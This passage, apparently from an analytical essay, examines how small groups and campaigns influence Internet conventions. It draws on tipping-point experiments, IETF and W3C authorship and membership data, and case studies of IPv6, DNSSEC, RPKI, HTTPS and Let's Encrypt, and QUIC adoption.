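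The accomplices also had an easier task than real campaigners. Each match or mismatch was worth ten US cents, and typing a different name cost nothing. In a group of 24 with six accomplices, an accomplice would at first meet someone using the old name in 18 of every 23 rounds. A company that made its product incompatible with nearly four-fifths of its customers' contacts would probably give up long before it converted them.

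Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a version of the naming game with language models in place of people. As in the experiments with people, committed minorities could overturn a convention that the rest of the population had settled on. But switching conventions in such a game still doesn't require replacing equipment or risk losing customers, as it can for a network operator.

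### A norm that almost everyone would leave

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members came to want a change and had to decide whether to risk going first, whereas Centola's players had no particular attachment to a name. They placed 1,020 people in 54 laboratory societies, most with 20 members. In each period, a computer paired people at random and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. The rewards then shifted, one person at a time, until everyone would have earned more from green, and everyone knew about the shift.

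Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, and a person's penalty grew with the number of others choosing the opposite colour. The first to try green therefore paid the most. Let b be the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p the largest possible penalty. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that green becomes worthwhile, even for someone who expects to have no influence on others, once the share of people already choosing it reaches

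tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

If the penalty is 10 and the benefit 4, the threshold is 30 per cent. If the benefit is only 1.4, it is 43 per cent.

People who do expect to influence others will move sooner. Suppose someone thinks that choosing green now will bring the change forward by g periods. That person's own threshold is

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + g) × b/p

If the benefit is 4, a person will choose green before anyone else does if they believe they can speed up the change by one and a half periods. If the benefit is 1.4, they would have to believe they could speed it up by more than six periods. Few people are that confident, and the researchers predicted from simulations that change would become unlikely above a threshold of about 35 per cent.

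The outcomes were close to that prediction, as Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler reported in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change, or smaller penalty | 30% or 23% | 11 of 12 |
| Participants set the penalties themselves | Varied | 1 of 6 |
| Information about what people preferred, or a poll | 43% | 10 of 12 |

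In the baseline societies, the share choosing green never passed 20 per cent, even when nearly everyone would have been better off with it. Most of the societies that set their own penalties made change harder, though they could have made it easier. People who still preferred blue first imposed high penalties on those who departed from the group's choice. People who preferred green later did the same, to avoid the losses of a messy transition. By the time almost everyone wanted green, the penalties they had set were keeping them on blue.

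The poll is the most encouraging result for anyone with little power. In period 14, it let participants state their preferred colour, without changing the benefit or the penalty. One organiser can run a poll without first recruiting a quarter of the population. A hum at an IETF meeting gives the people in the room similar information. But the poll worked because most participants already wanted to switch. Someone whose goal the group does not share would only learn from a poll that they are outnumbered.

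Making societies smaller, showing people at once what others had chosen, and giving extra rewards to the first movers did not reliably end bad norms either. Fast feedback could even prevent change, perhaps because everybody could see immediately how few had switched. In the societies that did abandon a bad norm, a few people helped bring about the change by continuing to choose green at their own expense. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than the others.

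*Integrating behavioural experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* describes a method for estimating how many of a person's friends must change their behaviour before that person does. The estimates predicted individual choices in new tasks moderately well, and a campaign could use them to decide whom to approach first. Applying the method to network operators would be harder, because a company's decision depends on budgets and contracts as well as its engineers' views.

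In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) let subjects choose between competing platforms and found that they seldom stayed on the inferior one. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts that a head start alone can keep a worse technology in place. It is also compatible with Andreoni's baseline result, because people can leave a bad platform or norm if they lose little by moving early, and may stay for a long time if they would lose a lot. Laboratory subjects also have nothing like the typists' training that David thought had locked in the keyboard.

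### Pushes on the live Internet

Some researchers have tested small interventions on working websites, where the outcome mattered to the people involved. In 2014, van de Rijt and colleagues chose projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had received no money and randomly gave each one zero, one or four donations. Projects given four attracted about eight times as many further donations as projects given none. But they did not do significantly better than projects given one, and van de Rijt notes that neither group reached its funding goal more often than projects given none.

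One vote can also influence later votes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments on a discussion site an extra positive vote, an extra negative vote or no extra vote. Comments that started with a positive vote attracted more positive votes afterwards. Those that started with a negative vote attracted more votes of both kinds, which seemed to cancel out, leaving a net effect close to zero.

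Donating or voting takes a few seconds, but network operators have to change equipment that their customers depend on. Two randomised trials have tested whether a small team of researchers can persuade them to do it. The first followed the discovery in April 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many web servers used for encryption. The flaw let attackers read private data from a server's memory. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) describe how they found servers that were still vulnerable and wrote to their operators, choosing at random whom to notify first. Operators notified first patched their servers at a higher rate than those still waiting.

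Lone and colleagues (2022) tried to persuade network operators to adopt source address validation, a filter that stops computers inside a network from sending packets under a forged address. Attackers use forged addresses to flood their victims with traffic. The researchers varied the wording of their messages and the way they contacted operators. None of the messages significantly increased filtering compared with the control group, which received no message.

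The most likely reason for the difference is who benefits. A Heartbleed patch protects the operator who installs it, so a warning only has to give them information they lacked. The address filter mainly protects other people's networks, while the operator who installs it pays for the work and risks blocking legitimate customers by mistake. In Andreoni's terms, the message does not change b or p, and for a single operator b may be close to zero. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the two trials used different methods and took place eight years apart.

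The laboratory results are useful for infrastructure mainly as a guide to what to change. Andreoni's groups switched when switching became more rewarding or less risky, or when people learned that others wanted to switch too. An engineer can sometimes create these conditions, for example by writing software that makes a new protocol easy to install. The precise thresholds are much less useful, because every player in Centola's groups counted equally, whereas networks differ enormously in size. Winning over a handful of the largest networks might achieve more than winning over a quarter of all operators, and an experiment with 24 interchangeable strangers cannot show how many large networks it would take.

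Even the Heartbleed warnings count as steering only in a limited sense. They led operators to patch sooner, as the researchers intended, which reduced the time their servers were exposed. But the researchers later warned the operators they had initially left unwarned, so the trial measured how much the warnings sped up patching and could not show how many operators would never have patched without one.

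## Who shapes standards: statistics from the IETF and the W3C

Warnings to network operators can speed up a repair, but they don't change the Internet's rules. Anyone who wants to change them usually has to get a proposal through a standards body, where most fail. Between 2000 and 2003, overworked clerks at the IETF accidentally created something close to a randomised trial of how much an author's name helps a proposal.

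### The missing names

The IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts a week in those years, averaging 23 pages each, so nobody could read them all. A short email announced each draft to the whole community, with its title, authors and a summary. Clerks typed in the names for new drafts by hand, and when they were busy, they often typed one name followed by "et al." or left some names out. They were busiest just before the IETF's three yearly meetings, when many drafts arrived. Whether a name appeared therefore had little to do with who the author was or how good the draft was.

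*What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) used these emails to measure what a well-known name is worth. It counted an author as high-status if that person had ever chaired a working group. The main sample was 3,719 drafts that people submitted on their own initiative. For 127 of these, the announcement left out the name of a chair who had helped write the draft. Readers who opened the draft could still find every author on its front page.

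A simple comparison of chairs' drafts with and without the missing name would have been misleading. Drafts that arrived in the rush before a meeting may have been less polished, or may have had less attention because so many others arrived with them. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore also measured how much lower the publication rate was when the clerks left out ordinary authors' names, and subtracted that. Their simplest model implies these publication rates:

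| Authors of the draft | All names shown | Names left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working group chair | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 points |
| At least one chair | 15.6% | 3.9% (chair's name missing) | 11.7 points |

With all the names shown, drafts by chairs had a 10.1-point advantage. When names were missing, the drop was 6.6 points larger for chairs than for other authors, which is about two-thirds of that advantage. This difference amounts to roughly one extra publication for every 15 drafts with a chair's name visible. The rest of the advantage may come from better ideas or from experience in guiding a document through review. Because the key group had only 127 drafts, the true effect of the name could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 points.

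Readers were probably responding to an author's track record more than to the position of chair, although the experiment cannot fully separate the two because chairs tend to have published more. When Simcoe and Waguespack measured status by how many RFCs the authors had already published, seeing the names again accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. When they put both measures into one model, the effect of a chair's name almost disappeared, while the effect of a publication record remained.

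A name seems to work mainly by attracting attention. The average draft came up on 1.4 mailing lists. Having a chair as an author raised the number of lists and the number of revisions by 0.7 each, but most of both gains disappeared when the announcement left out the chair's name. These gains are small, but even one early discussion can improve a draft, and drafts that get none usually expire after six months. An unknown engineer might get some of this benefit by working with a well-known co-author, since the result held among drafts on which the chair was not the first author. However, these chairs had helped write the drafts, so the experiment doesn't show what a famous person's name would add to a draft that person had barely read.

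The effect did not appear in a second sample, of 1,326 drafts that working groups had already taken up. The IETF published 47 per cent of these, compared with 7 per cent of the individual drafts. Drafts with a chair among their authors still had a 17.9-point advantage, but hiding the chair's name made no measurable difference. Simcoe and Waguespack infer that people rely on names when they have too many proposals to read, and stop doing so once a group has decided that a proposal deserves attention. That is plausible, but the estimate of the name's effect is much less precise in this sample than in the first, and is compatible with an effect of 15 points in either direction.

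Only working group drafts can become IETF standards. Individual drafts normally become RFCs of other kinds, which may describe a new use for a protocol or lessons from running one. The best causal evidence that names matter comes from individual drafts, so most of the documents behind it could not have become standards.

Readers who favour well-known authors may be biased, or they may have learned that such authors write better drafts. To tell these apart, Simcoe and Waguespack borrowed a test from the economist Gary Becker. If reviewers had held chairs to a lower standard, some of the chairs' weak drafts would have been published, and their RFCs would have been cited less on average. Among 479 RFCs that began as individual drafts, other RFCs cited those by chairs far more often than the rest, while patents cited both groups at similar rates. Academic journals cited the chairs' RFCs significantly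 less in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that names were a fair guide to quality. The test is weak because IETF engineers may cite chairs for the same reason they read them, and patents and journals each provided only about one citation per RFC. A few outstanding documents by chairs could also hide several poor ones.

### The best-connected participants

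Later studies cover much more of the IETF's activity but have nothing like random assignment, so they show who is prominent without establishing what effect that prominence has.

In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues (2022) mapped two decades of IETF email as a network of 22,138 participants, linking two people whenever one replied to the other on a public mailing list. They ranked the participants by betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest chain of contacts between two other people. If two groups of five engineers are connected only through Ana, she lies on every chain between the 25 pairs of engineers from different groups, so she scores highly even if she seldom writes.

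The top 10 per cent on this measure sent 43.75 per cent of the emails. Perkins (2024), a co-author of the study, gives the figure as 60 per cent in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods*, but the published paper has the lower one. Some of this concentration is expected, because people who write a lot also get more replies, and so more links.

To measure how much the community depended on these people, Khare and colleagues removed them from the network, starting with the best connected. After each removal, they measured the largest group of participants still connected by chains of replies. In the network for 2000 to 2004, removing the top 5 per cent shrank this group by more than half. In the network for 2015 to 2019, the same reduction required removing the top 15 per cent, so the IETF had become less dependent on its core.

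This test only removes people from a record of old conversations. If Ana really left, some of the ten engineers would probably start writing to each other directly. Being able to split a community by leaving it is also closer to being able to break it than to being able to steer it.

Joining the core takes years, and it took longer towards the end of the period than at the start. Those who reach the top 10 per cent stay there for at least six or seven years on average. Most working group chairs were prominent before they were appointed, with 87.5 per cent already in the top fifth of the email network the year before. Their prominence grew further after appointment, so holding the office adds some prominence of its own.

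Newcomers have less contact with experienced participants. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly 55 per cent of junior authors received messages from fewer than ten senior contributors, while nearly 65 per cent of senior authors heard from more than ten. Even so, about 30 per cent of each year's RFC authors had never published one before.

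The tone of IETF discussions, which message counts don't capture, may lead a good engineer who dislikes arguing in public to give up long before reaching the core. Corinne Cath, an ethnographer who has written about cultural barriers in the IETF, described its style as "Loud men, talking loudly". Perkins quotes her alongside an analysis of IETF emails, which found that well-connected people wrote more informally than others and could be more forceful. Working group chairs were more collaborative in tone and less likely to use words about politics, religion or ethnicity.

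Khare and colleagues also tested whether an author's position in the network predicts success. Their sample contained 11,632 drafts, and working groups had adopted 17 per cent of them. Given one adopted draft and one that was not, a model using only the authors' centrality ranked the adopted one higher 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding all the researchers' other data about the authors, along with the text of emails about the draft, raised the model's figure to 74.4 per cent. The number of drafts the authors had submitted before did not help predict adoption, so submitting many proposals is apparently a poor way to gain influence.

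Khare and colleagues' data cannot establish their claim that having influential authors increases a draft's chances, because experienced engineers both know more people and know better what a group will accept. The "et al." experiment offers some support for knowledge as the explanation, at least inside working groups, where chairs kept their advantage when their names were missing.

### Who pays the engineers

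Much of the IETF's core works for a few companies. Khare and colleagues identified the 915 most influential draft authors of 2015 to 2019 and found that 342 of them worked for just ten organisations. Some 253 worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper, which all make network equipment. Data from McQuistin and colleagues on the authors of published RFCs show how the pool has changed:

| Share of RFC authors | 2001 | 2020 |
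|---|---|---|
| Ten largest affiliations | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| Universities and similar institutions | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| North America | 75% | 44% |
| Europe | 17% | 40% |
| Asia | 6% | 14% |

The authors have become more international, and a growing share of them work for a few employers. Cisco had the largest share in every year, with about 12 per cent in 2020, when Huawei was second with 7.1 per cent. Africa and South America each supplied only about half a per cent.

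The IETF responds to worries about corporate control by saying that people take part as individuals. Doty (2021), in *Analyzing IETF Data*, accepts that individuals may be the basic unit of the IETF's work but adds that their employers influence where the resources go. Both points have some support. The announcements in the "et al." experiment listed names without employers, so readers were reacting at least partly to the person. An engineer can take a personal reputation to a new job, but building it requires years of meetings and email, which somebody has to pay for.

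This affects how much credit an individual author deserves. If Cisco wants a protocol extended and one of its engineers declines, Cisco can ask another, so the first engineer is easy to replace. An engineer who persuades her employer to support her own idea is harder to replace, but the two cases look the same in authorship records.

The records of who works for whom are also unreliable. People type their affiliation into an open text field and write it in different ways, according to an IETF workshop report. The workshop's participants also discussed tracing indirect affiliations through funding. For example, a consultant might list her own firm while a manufacturer pays for her time.

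No company employs close to a majority of authors, and competitors often write together. Drafts by authors from more than one organisation rose from 772 in 2000–2004 to 3,083 in 2015–2019. Huawei and other firms kept collaborating at a similar rate after the United States placed Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. An engineer who can get rivals to agree on a text may therefore have more influence than one who works for the largest company, though nobody has measured this.

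### Three years to publication

The median time from an RFC's first draft to its publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020, according to McQuistin and colleagues. RFCs also went through more revisions and cited more earlier documents, though they did not get longer. The number of requirements per page rose until about 2010. But neither the citations nor the requirements were strongly related to how long a document took to publish.

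A better explanation may be that authors now have to deal with more people. In 2000, 5.5 per cent of RFC authors exchanged email with more than 25 others during the year. By 2015, almost a quarter did. More people make more comments, and each round of comments can require another draft.

Commercial interests probably add to the delay. Simcoe and Waguespack cite Simcoe's earlier finding that review is much less contentious for documents outside the standards track. Companies have more reason to fight over a document that their competitors' products may have to follow. But standards are also harder to get right, so this difference doesn't prove that commercial stakes caused the slowdown since 2001.

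Whatever its cause, the delay makes it harder to steer a standard than to block one. An engineer can write a serious technical objection in an afternoon, but the draft's author may have to keep answering objections for three years. Someone whose employer wants the result can do that. A volunteer with another job could perhaps do it for one draft, but not for ten.

### Seats at the W3C

Organisations pay to belong to the W3C. In *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) used data from July 2024 to count how many people each one sent, separating chartered groups from open ones. The chartered groups, which include the working groups that write Web standards, admit only members, staff and invited experts. Anyone can join the open groups, where people often develop ideas that later become standards.

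Twenty of the 397 organisations in the chartered groups held half the seats. Xavier and colleagues measure this inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation has the same number of seats and approaches 1 if one organisation has them all. The index was 0.44 for the open groups and 0.68 for the chartered ones. If nine out of ten organisations had one seat each, the tenth would need about 11 seats to bring the index to 0.44, and 32 to bring it to 0.68. The researchers suspect that membership fees favour large organisations and those most eager to influence the standards.

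Google had 693 representatives across all the W3C's groups, chartered and open, three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. The four organisations with the most representatives all make major browsers. Large companies supplied 69 per cent of the members' representatives, and organisations based in the United States supplied 66 per cent.

Each organisation has one vote, however many of these seats it fills. A large delegation can still follow many discussions at once and make a position look widely shared. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that editing a specification or chairing a group may also matter a great deal, but their figures don't measure either.

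The direction of causation is also uncertain. Google may have influence because it sends hundreds of engineers, or it may send them because it builds the most widely used browser and needs to know what it will be asked to implement. In the second case, halving its delegation would hardly weaken it, because it could still decline to build a feature, and web developers can make little use of a feature that the most popular browser lacks.

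Smaller participants have more room to influence standards than the totals suggest, because the W3C resembles a collection of separate projects. Xavier and colleagues sorted its 38 largest groups into five topics according to which organisations sent people to the same groups. Of the organisations represented there, 91 per cent had more than half their participants in a single topic. A small organisation that cares about geographic data can join a group that few of the largest organisations follow closely. Individuals can also join, as 147 people did solely as invited experts, with no other affiliation.

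Individuals and small groups have much less room to shape privacy standards. The topic with the most representatives combined core browser technology, advertising and privacy, because many of the same organisations take part in all three. Large companies as a whole were unusually interested in the group on improving Web advertising. A campaigner who joins the W3C to limit the tracking of users will therefore find that the companies that depend on tracking already take part.

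### From the text to the network

Authorship figures can understate a company's power over the Internet. Microsoft employed 0.7 per cent of RFC authors in 2020, but it decided which protocols to build into Windows. The figures can also overstate an author's power. For example, browser makers did not follow the IETF's cookie standard.

McQuistin and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the RFCs people deploy. They started from 251 RFCs that Nikkhah and colleagues had labelled by success, and added information about authors and email discussions for the 155 where they had it. Their best model for predicting success scored 0.822 on a scale where 1 means identifying every success without labelling any failure a success. Successful RFCs tended to build on existing work and to state clearly what they required and where they applied.

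Those associations come from a small sample, and a clear specification may simply indicate that its authors already had a working product. But the associations fit the economics of switching, since operators give up little when they adopt a protocol that extends what they already run.

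## What happens after a standard is published: measured adoption

Many of the changes engineers have wanted most are expensive for the organisations that have to make them, and some remain half finished decades after a standards body approved the standard.

| Protocol | What it adds | Standard | Adoption | Who has to act and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Far more addresses | 1998 | About 50% of Google's users (2026) | Access networks, websites, equipment makers |
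| HTTPS | Encrypted web pages | 2000 | About 80% of page loads in Firefox (2025) | Each website |
| DNSSEC | Signed answers from the Domain Name System | 2005 | Under 10% of names signed (2026) | Name owners sign, lookup services check |
| RPKI | Signed records of who may announce an address | 2012 | About 50% of routes covered (2026) | Address holders sign, networks check |
| QUIC | Faster, encrypted transport | 2021 | About 7% of Internet traffic (2017) | Makers of browsers and apps, server operators |

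The figures for IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI come from Bucknall and colleagues. The HTTPS figure comes from ISRG's *10 years* (2025), a retrospective by the non-profit that runs a free encryption service. Google's engineers made the QUIC estimate four years before the standard appeared. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the protocols.

### Why IPv6 took so long

Estimates of adoption differ even for IPv6 alone. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of people reaching Google over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 per cent. The share was 73 per cent in France, 10 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Egypt. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 42 per cent. APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, weights each country by its estimated number of Internet users, which probably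 explains most of the difference.

Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube. At a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand traffic to one another, IPv6 made up only about 10 per cent of traffic. A reader commenting on the APNIC article suggested that one reason is that big content companies keep copies of popular videos inside access networks, so much of the IPv6 traffic never crosses an exchange.

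The old protocol, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for today's devices. IPv6 has vastly more, but its packets have a different format, so a machine that supports only IPv4 cannot send or receive them. It can communicate with an IPv6-only machine only through an intermediary.

In January 1983 the managers of the ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew, turned off its old protocol, leaving only TCP/IP. Engineers call such a switch a flag day. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thaler (2017) considers flag days impractical once many organisations are involved. The alternative is for everyone to run both protocols for a while. That costs more, and the old protocol can keep spreading meanwhile, which makes it harder to remove.

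If all of an online shop's customers have IPv4 and half also have IPv6, adding IPv6 brings the shop no new customers and gives it two systems to maintain and secure. Dropping IPv4 would lose it half its customers. Even if 95 per cent had IPv6, it would still lose one in twenty, so the shop keeps paying for IPv4 until almost all its customers have IPv6. Unlike an adopter in the critical-mass models, this shop gains nothing from the growing number of IPv6 users as long as they also keep IPv4.

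Network address translation (NAT) eased the address shortage by letting many devices share one IPv4 address. Whoever installs it benefits immediately and needs nobody else's cooperation. The Internet Architecture Board urged engineers to treat such fixes as temporary and warned against general dependence on them. NAT spread anyway, and each improvement to it reduced the incentive to move to IPv6.

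Supporters of IPv6 tried most of the obvious ways to promote it. Regional registries cut their fees and offered training, but Thaler finds little evidence that this had a significant effect. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support the protocol. Few of these measures were strong enough to increase adoption much. Some early advocates exaggerated the security benefits or predicted that IPv4 addresses would run out years sooner than they did, which made the protocol's case somewhat less credible.

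A campaign by the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, does seem to have helped the adoption of IPv6. A company that turned on IPv6 alone risked losing customers to its rivals if some users' equipment handled it badly. For World IPv6 Day in 2011, the Internet Society persuaded competing companies to turn it on for the same day and then turn it off again. Some had no trouble and left it on. At World IPv6 Launch a year later, websites turned it on permanently, and large access providers aimed to enable it for at least 1 per cent of their users. Thaler credits the Internet Society's coordination with much of the success. But registries were running out of IPv4 addresses at about the same time, which would also have pushed companies towards IPv6.

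Thaler dates the significant rise to a few years after those shortages began. Established providers had already paid for IPv4 networks and wanted a return on them. New companies had no such investment and too few IPv4 addresses, so IPv6 could lower their costs from the start. APNIC cites Reliance Jio, which built a large mobile network in India with IPv6 as its primary protocol.

### Signed names and signed routes

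The Domain Name System originally gave users no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so an attacker could send a bank's customers to a false site. Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the owner of a name sign its records. The signature is useful only if someone checks it, and this is usually done by a resolver, the server that looks up names for an access provider's customers.

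The single-digit figure covers only signing, which millions of name owners would each have to set up. Checking has spread further because one resolver operator can turn it on for all its users. Visitors are protected only when the name is signed and their resolver checks the signature. Signing also creates a new risk for the owner, since a mistake in the signature makes the site unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks.

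Routing has a similar weakness, because a network can announce addresses that belong to somebody else and draw their traffic to itself. With the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record.

About half of routes now have signed RPKI records, but a record protects a route only where other networks check it. The registries run services that make signing easy, and when one of the few very large networks rejects false routes, it also protects the smaller networks that rely on it. These may be the reasons RPKI has been adopted more widely than the signing of domain names. However, the protection from large networks gives smaller ones less reason to do their own checking.

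### Devices in the middle

Firewalls, home routers and other devices between the two ends of a connection inspect passing traffic, and many alter or discard anything their makers did not expect. This can lead to what engineers call ossification, in which parts of a protocol that nobody has used for a while stop working, even if the specification allows them.

The IETF standardised Explicit Congestion Notification in 2001. It lets a router mark packets to warn that a link is congested. Previously, routers could signal congestion only by dropping packets. In Thaler's account, some home routers crashed or restarted when they received marked packets. Firewalls then began to strip the markings or drop the packets, and deployment stalled.

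Adoption recovered because the developers of Linux and Windows changed a default. In the late 2000s, servers running these systems began to accept the new signal if the other machine requested it, but did not request it themselves. The change put no existing connection at risk and required no decision from website owners. Among the million most popular sites, support rose from almost zero in 2008, seven years after the standard was published, to 30 per cent in 2012 and 65 per cent in late 2014. Even so, a server's support has no effect until its visitors' machines request the signal and routers along the way mark the packets.

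Engineers have since looked for ways to keep protocols flexible. One is for browsers to constantly put meaningless values in fields reserved for future use, so that a device that rejects unknown values fails at once, while its maker can still fix it. Another is to make a new version look like an old one. Version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections, labels its opening message as version 1.2 because too many devices rejected the true number. A new protocol can also travel inside an old one. Early users of IPv6 often wrapped their packets in IPv4, which let them play games or share files without waiting for any network operator to support IPv6.

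### Encrypting the Web

The original Web sent pages as readable text, so anyone on the path between a visitor and a site could read or change them. HTTPS encrypts the same traffic with TLS. The IETF published the HTTPS specification in 2000, but for many years few sites apart from shops and banks used it. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017, half of the most popular sites did not use HTTPS by default, and most smaller ones did not support it at all.

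To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular domain name. Browsers accept certificates only from certificate authorities they trust. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work every year or so. About a fifth of certificates expired before their owners renewed them. Site owners bore all the expense and work, though much of the benefit went to visitors.

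In 2012, two teams were independently working on an automated certificate authority. Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, led one. Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla led the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The teams learned of each other's work, began working together in May 2013 and founded a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the service, which they called Let's Encrypt.

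Browsers would not have trusted certificates from an unknown organisation, and getting a new authority onto every phone and computer would have taken years. The founders considered buying an established authority's trusted key for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, the company IdenTrust agreed in October 2014 to vouch for their certificates with its own. ISRG says it could not have launched the service without this agreement. Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai and the Electronic Frontier Foundation provided the early money.

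Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the website's server obtains them without human help. The two sides follow a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment):

1. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt as its account.
2. It orders a certificate and lists the domain names that the certificate should cover.
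3. Let's Encrypt sends back a random code and a choice of ways to prove control of each name.
4. The program usually chooses to put the code in a file at a prescribed address on the website, and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the code is there, it accepts that the program controls the site.
6. The program sends a formal request containing the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt returns the signed certificate.

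Each certificate lasts 90 days, and the program repeats the process before the certificate expires. The short life encourages owners to automate, because few want to renew by hand every three months. Aas and colleagues argue that the service could be free only because it was automatic, and that charging for certificates would have made automation impractical. Without a charge, a hosting company with a million customers could request a million certificates without arranging a payment for each.

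Let's Encrypt spread largely through hosting companies, so it did not have to persuade tens of millions of site owners one at a time. By January 2019 half of the names with its certificates were on ten networks, and one group of hosting companies accounted for 27 per cent.

Let's Encrypt has stayed small. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs it, had 13 full-time staff in May 2019 and spent about $3 million in 2018. Let's Encrypt expected its 2025 costs to be about $4.5 million while it supported over 500 million websites, which is less than one cent per site (Let's Encrypt, 2025). It issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and its billionth in 2020, and by late 2025 it was often issuing ten million a day.

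### How much of the credit

The share of pages that people load over HTTPS matters more than the number of certificates. In Firefox, it grew as follows:

| Date | Page loads over HTTPS, worldwide |
|---|---|
| Start of 2016 | 39% |
| June 2017 | 58% |
| Early 2020 | 81% |
| December 2025 | About 80% |

The first and last figures are from Willison (2025), and the middle two are from Changelog's *Let's Encrypt*, which quotes the project's own announcement. ISRG describes a rise from below 30 per cent to about 80 per cent in roughly five years. If that rise ended around 2020, encryption was already spreading before Let's Encrypt opened.

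The headline of the University of Michigan's *How Let's Encrypt doubled the percentage of secure websites in four years* (2019) credits the project with the whole increase. But ISRG's director wrote in the organisation's annual report, "We can't claim all the credit for that" (ISRG, 2025).

Let's Encrypt contributed little directly to the rise in encrypted page loads. In early 2019, its certificates protected only 3.6 per cent of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Most page loads go to a few very popular sites, and these mainly used other certificate authorities. Even if none of the Let's Encrypt connections would otherwise have been encrypted, they amount to about three percentage points of all page loads, while the encrypted share had risen by roughly 30 points since the start of 2016. This comparison is rough, because loading one page can involve several connections.

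Popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had often been encrypted before. Aas and colleagues found that, among sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019, three-quarters of those using Let's Encrypt at the end had previously had a certificate from another issuer. In a sample of 141,000 of these consistently popular sites, the number without encryption fell by about 41,800, and about 30,200 were using Let's Encrypt at the end. If three-quarters of those 30,200 had also switched from another issuer, about 7,600 were new to encryption, equal to 18 per cent of the fall in unencrypted sites.

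Let's Encrypt deserves a much larger share of the credit for HTTPS adoption among small sites. Most of the sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS, and by 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all other certificate authorities combined. A blog with a hundred readers would probably have had no encryption without a free certificate that its hosting company installed.

Site owners had several other reasons to encrypt during the same period. Google announced in 2014 that its search engine would slightly favour encrypted sites. The US government told federal agencies to encrypt all their websites by the end of 2016, though federal sites are a tiny part of the Web. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance gave large companies further reason to encrypt. Browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the Web's main protocol, only over encrypted connections, so site owners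 needed a certificate to use it.

Browser warnings came later. In January 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Much of the rise from 39 to 58 per cent happened before the warnings reached most sites. The warnings may explain more of the next 23 percentage points, but there is no control group, because everyone's browser changed at about the same time.

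These causes also depended on one another. Browser makers would have found it hard to warn people away from millions of small sites whose owners had no cheap way to comply. Free certificates made the warnings reasonable. Because the warnings also gave owners a reason to get certificates, any percentage split of the credit is partly arbitrary.

Two teams had the same idea in 2012, which suggests that someone would have built a similar service before long. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, and Cloudflare, which delivers other companies' websites through its own servers, began giving its customers free certificates in 2014. But no earlier authority had tried to combine free certificates with full automation. The founders probably brought cheap encryption to most small sites a few years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived, and they made the method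 an open standard that any authority can use. By the tests of intention, size and persistence, this is one of the clearest cases of a small group steering the Internet, although the group deserves only part of the credit.

### Both ends, one end, or everyone

Google changed the Web's transport layer with much less outside help. In 2013 it announced QUIC, which combines the functions of TCP and encryption and needs fewer exchanges before a page begins to load. Google made both the Chrome browser and the servers behind its search engine and YouTube, so it could put QUIC at both ends of a large share of the world's connections. If a network blocked QUIC, Chrome went back to TCP and the page still loaded.

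QUIC's designers also planned for firewalls and other devices between sender and receiver. QUIC travels inside the User Datagram Protocol, an old, simple transport protocol that most networks already let through. QUIC encrypts nearly all of its control information, so firewalls have little to inspect or become dependent on. By 2017, before the IETF had standardized it, QUIC carried an estimated 7 per cent of Internet traffic. The IETF published a standard in May 2021, after substantial changes that included replacing Google's encryption with TLS.

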